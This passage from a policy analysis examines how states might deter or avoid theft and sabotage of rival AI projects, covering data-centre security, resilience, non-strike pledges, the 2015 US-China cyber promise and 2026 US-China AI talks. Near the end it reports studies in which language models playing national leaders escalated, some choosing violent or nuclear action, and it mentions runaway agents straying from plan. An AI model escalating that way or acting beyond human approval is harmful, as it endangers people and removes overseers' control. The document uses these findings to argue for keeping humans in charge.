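| How fast is a recursion? | AI systems leap ahead in days or weeks | Progress takes many months and foreign agencies follow it |
| Can states judge a rival's project? | More surprises like DeepSeek's | Agencies repeatedly identify the dangerous projects and ignore the harmless ones |
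| How much does sabotage achieve? | Developers recover within weeks | A well-protected project stops and stays stopped |
| How does the victim react? | It retaliates, or hides its project and speeds up | It slows down and agrees to inspections |

Hendrycks and Khoja come closest to a concession in the first row, where they allow that a recursion might be too close to superintelligence to serve as a red line. The last row is harder to use against them because they count it as a success for MAIM if threats slow the race or make it more careful. If a victim hid its project in response, they could say that it had revealed its hostile intentions. They would still need to say how much escalation would outweigh those benefits.

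Some evidence would also weaken the critics' case. MIRI's doubts rest partly on never having seen an exercise in which sabotage halted AI development, so even one such exercise would be some evidence against them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum treat the vulnerability of state-backed projects as an open empirical question. An attack that crippled a heavily guarded project would help answer it, though nobody should want such an attack to happen.

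Much of this evidence would be secret. Governments could test whether they can judge foreign AI projects by recording their forecasts and checking them against later disclosures, but they would be unlikely to publish the results. Ten years without superintelligence or known sabotage would not settle the question either, because Hendrycks could credit deterrence, while Wildeford and Delaney could answer that the technology was harder to build than anyone expected.

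## What would lower the risk?

Governments can reduce the incentive for theft and sabotage without first resolving whether threats of sabotage prevent conflict. A thief who can't reach the model weights, or a saboteur who can't do lasting damage, has little reason to try. Other proposals aim to change how governments interpret each other's intentions.

### Keeping thieves out

If a developer could stop a rival great power from copying its weights, its government would have no theft to interrupt and nothing to retrieve. The government could then stay out of the rival's network, and the rival would have no defensive intrusion to mistake for preparation to attack. This is the best argument for raising developers from about level 3 on RAND's security scale to levels 4 and 5. Better security also requires no agreement with the rival.

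Companies will probably not reach adequate security on their own. IAPS argues that they are likely to spend too little on it because they don't bear the harm a theft does to national security and competitors. Drawing on 21 experts, it found no security standard specifically for AI data centres. It proposes developing one that starts with current best practice and works up to protection against the most capable states. Governments could then make the standard a condition of contracts and chip exports. Export conditions matter because shortages of energy and permits will push many data centres outside the West, where IAPS considers them especially vulnerable.

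IAPS gives no total cost, but it says that building protection in from the start is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and sometimes the only way. Operators raised their spending on physical assets by 40% between 2022 and 2024 and plan to spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year, so each year of delay leaves more buildings to refit. Some of the proposed steps are small, such as adding two programme managers at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, to work on the security of chips and supply chains. Their work would include defences against side-channel attacks, in which spies infer secrets such as encryption keys from a machine's power use or electromagnetic emissions.

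Nobody has shown that level 5 is achievable, and IAPS concedes that foreign hackers often breach even high-security government systems. A rival would still have to use one of its few top-priority operations to steal from a developer at level 4, which would make thefts rarer.

The main weakness of better protection against theft is that a rival who can no longer steal a model may be more tempted to sabotage it. Such protection therefore works best alongside measures that make sabotage less useful.

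### Surviving an attack

*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways of countering rivals' AI-enabled weapons. In nuclear strategy, a country "rides out" a first strike if it can absorb the attack and still respond. Frelinger and Mueller, both at RAND, want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, and to keep its later options open. They do not aim to win the race to AGI or to slow it down.

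Resilience makes a state a less attractive target, and good countermeasures make it less inclined to attack its rivals. In the earlier invented example, state A expected that sabotaging B's project would avert a loss of 1.5 but cause A a loss of 1.1. If B's spare computing and backup power cut the chance of success from 30% to 20%, the benefit would fall to 1.0, which is too little to justify sabotage. If A instead prepared so well for B's stronger AI that its loss from falling behind dropped from 100 to 70, the benefit would fall to 1.05, which is also too little.

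The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because missile submarines that survive a first strike can destroy the attacker's cities, while a surviving data centre can only resume training. Unless the state can retaliate by other means, resilience can therefore discourage an attack only by keeping the damage small.

Spare capacity could also make a government bolder. In Schneider's war game, many players whose nuclear command was vulnerable said this had made them more careful. A government that felt safe from sabotage might push harder for dominance or sabotage others more freely. Still, spare capacity helps against missiles, ordinary faults and a developer's own runaway agents, so much of the spending would be worthwhile even if it deterred nobody.

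### Promising not to strike

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr suggests that the United States and China formally commit not to preempt each other's AI progress, and that the United States make this official doctrine. He combines the pledge with better intelligence on foreign AI, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and broad resilience, which he calls the most important part. He names the combination "Resilient Equilibrium".

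Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps and to reach some fields long before others. Testing discoveries and building factories for new products take time, so a lead in the laboratory may take years to become power. If he is right, no government will face a single moment when it must either attack or give in. He expects instead a series of separate dangers, such as an engineered pathogen or an attack on infrastructure, which bombing a rival's data centre would not prevent.

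Mazarr's argument is weaker if AI systems speed up AI research abruptly. He accepts that governments could still act rashly if they believed a sudden jump was coming. A promise alone would also fail in Root's game, where sabotage is always the better choice. Mazarr says the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to solve the problem.

Parts of his proposal also conflict. He wants the United States to hide and disperse parts of its AI industry while learning as much as possible about China's. If China did the same, each government would be hiding what the other needed to see, and both would have to spy harder. A pledge would be more credible if each side also disclosed something the other could check, such as the locations of its largest data centres.

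States could agree not to attack each other's AI data centres, as India and Pakistan have done with nuclear installations. Under an agreement signed in 1988, the two countries promise not to attack these sites and exchange lists of them every January. A similar agreement for data centres would make an attack easier to recognise as a deliberate breach. But a strike on a reactor can spread radiation across a border, which gives the attacker a reason for restraint that doesn't apply to data centres. Many data centres also serve armed forces, which would be reluctant to declare them off limits in wartime.

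A rule about conduct is easier to check than a rule about what a model can do. Inspectors under a 1987 treaty had to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked identical from outside, and experts built a device that told them apart by their neutron emissions. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) points out that nobody has a comparable measurement for AI, that private companies lead AI development, and that the technology may change before negotiators finish. It therefore looks to confidence-building measures, which reduce risk through openness and cooperation without setting limits.

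### Limits on targets and agents

A government can also limit its own operations without an agreement. It could let its hackers disable the servers that relay stolen files but forbid them to alter anything in a rival's training cluster. The rival would then be less likely to mistake a response to theft for an attack on its AI project.

A limit on which systems a state will attack can reassure others only if it is public, but publishing it shows thieves where they can keep stolen weights safe from attack.

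A ban on entering power and cooling controls would be easier to accept, because spies would lose little intelligence by staying out of them. It would also make any intrusion there a clearer sign of planned sabotage, and the victim could object before any damage occurred. But the United States and China would both have to give up some pre-positioning, and neither has shown any wish to do so.

AI agents also need a person in charge, because an operation can stray from its plan without anyone choosing to escalate. Fujimoto and Benz describe a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues, who had five language models play national leaders in a simulated world. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. Xu and colleagues later tested 12 newer models and found that better reasoning did not remove such behaviour. Both groups tested models well behind today's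 best, but their results support keeping human control.

Approving an operation once, at the start, may not be enough, because an agent can then take thousands of steps. A more useful rule would require approval before an agent first alters or deletes something, because that is when spying becomes an attack. The rule would slow agents somewhat, and a commander under pressure might approve requests without reading them.

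### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

The best available test of such restraint is the promise Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced on 25 September 2015. Each government agreed not to conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of intellectual property "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The promise did not cover spying for national security. The two governments also set up a high-level dialogue on cybercrime, with a hotline for disputes over requests for help.

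FireEye, an American security company, counted about 60 active break-ins by groups it linked to China in February 2013 and fewer than ten in May 2016. The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, so the promise cannot explain all of it. FireEye also pointed to Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, publicity about Chinese hacking, and American pressure. The United States charged five Chinese officers with hacking in May 2014, and was preparing sanctions in the weeks before the 2015 summit.

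Researchers disagreed about how much hacking had stopped. CrowdStrike, another American security company, reported that hackers tied to the Chinese government had targeted seven technology and pharmaceutical companies within three weeks of the promise, starting the day after it. Security companies can count only the hacking they detect, and much of the work was moving from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose hackers were more careful. Some of the reported fall may therefore be hacking that went undetected.

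The fall in Chinese hacking after the 2015 agreement was probably partly real. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China was well beyond the bounds of the agreement but that the number of attacks had dropped dramatically since 2015. A month later, US prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers with a long campaign of theft on behalf of the Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations. By then the two countries were in a trade war, and China had less goodwill to lose by breaking the agreement.

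The 2015 US-China promise not to hack companies for commercial gain may have prolonged a decline in Chinese hacking of US companies that sanctions threats and Chinese reforms had started, but it did not outlast the political conditions behind it. A similar promise on AI would be harder to keep. The 2015 agreement depended on separating commercial theft from national security spying, and stealing a frontier model can be both. The more Washington describes these models as strategic assets, the more easily Beijing can claim that copying them is ordinary espionage. Compliance would also be harder to measure because there are few leading developers, and a handful of intrusions a year is too few to show a trend.

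### What Washington and Beijing have agreed in 2026

China was first to announce the current talks. Its foreign ministry said on 19 May, after President Trump's visit to Beijing, that the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI (Xinhua 2026, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*). CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted soon after the summit that the United States had issued no similar statement. Bessent had described something narrower, a protocol to keep non-state actors from exploiting the most powerful models (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*).

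In September, after Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments published nearly identical commitments that create an AI dialogue and promise a communication channel for AI incidents (both texts are quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The Chinese list, in Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), adds that the two armed forces will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible".

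Most of the remaining detail comes from Bessent. On 10 November he said the dialogue should prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). On 20 November, after the leaders met in Shenzhen, he told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)).

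Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), China's account of their Shenzhen meeting, does not mention military AI. It reports that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but does not present this as a joint commitment.

| Subject | Published commitment | Officials' accounts |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both texts: next exchange in or by November | Bessent: sharing of testing methods |
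| AI incident channel | Both texts: the two sides will establish one | Bessent: prompt warnings of serious incidents |
| Military crisis communication | Chinese text: memorandum to follow | None |
| Humans in military AI decisions | None in China's account of Shenzhen | Bessent: both leaders agreed |

The last row has a precedent. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, would decide on any use of nuclear weapons, according to GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes*. Bessent's version covers far more, but neither side has explained how it would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Bessent also spoke of "major" military operations, and a covert operation by AI agents against a training run might not count as major, or as military if an intelligence agency ran it. At a summit in Spain, both countries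 declined to join a multinational declaration on responsible military AI, although China used the summit to promote its own idea of "human-centered" military AI, according to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*.

The incident channel could do more to keep states from misreading each other's intent. If a Chinese company's test agents broke into an American laboratory, a quick warning from Beijing might stop Washington from treating the intrusion as an attack. But Beijing could send that warning only if the company had told it. According to IAPS, most American AI companies have no duty to report incidents. Without such reports, Washington would often have no incident to warn Beijing about. IAPS recommends that companies share both incidents and near misses with the government.

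Washington would also have to believe the warning, which a saboteur could fake. The two sides could agree in advance on details to include in an alert, such as the times of the intrusion and the addresses the agents used, so that the victim could check them against its own records. No such procedure is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The published commitments also do not mention theft of models or sabotage of data centres.

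Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University worries that a malfunction could look like a coordinated attack. In *Beyond the AI Race*, she doubts that sweeping agreements are realistic and suggests technical exchanges on safety testing, a shared vocabulary of risk, and ways to communicate about incidents "where attribution is uncertain". She also proposes joint or parallel exercises on system failure and misinterpretation. The exercises would show how Chinese officials respond to an ambiguous intrusion, which no published war game has tested. Her proposals would not restrain deliberate theft or sabotage, but officials could start on them without trusting each other much.

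China has also proposed a broader rule in its 2020 Global Initiative on Data Security, which calls on states to oppose stealing or damaging important data in other countries' critical infrastructure. The United States now counts data centres as critical infrastructure, so the rule could cover model weights. Chinese intrusions into American networks would also violate it, as would many American intrusions into Chinese networks. The initiative provides no way to verify compliance.

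Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Finishing the military memorandum there would be useful, because the AI channel, as Bessent describes it, is for incidents involving models, but a failed cooling system in a data centre may at first look like an attack by a foreign military.
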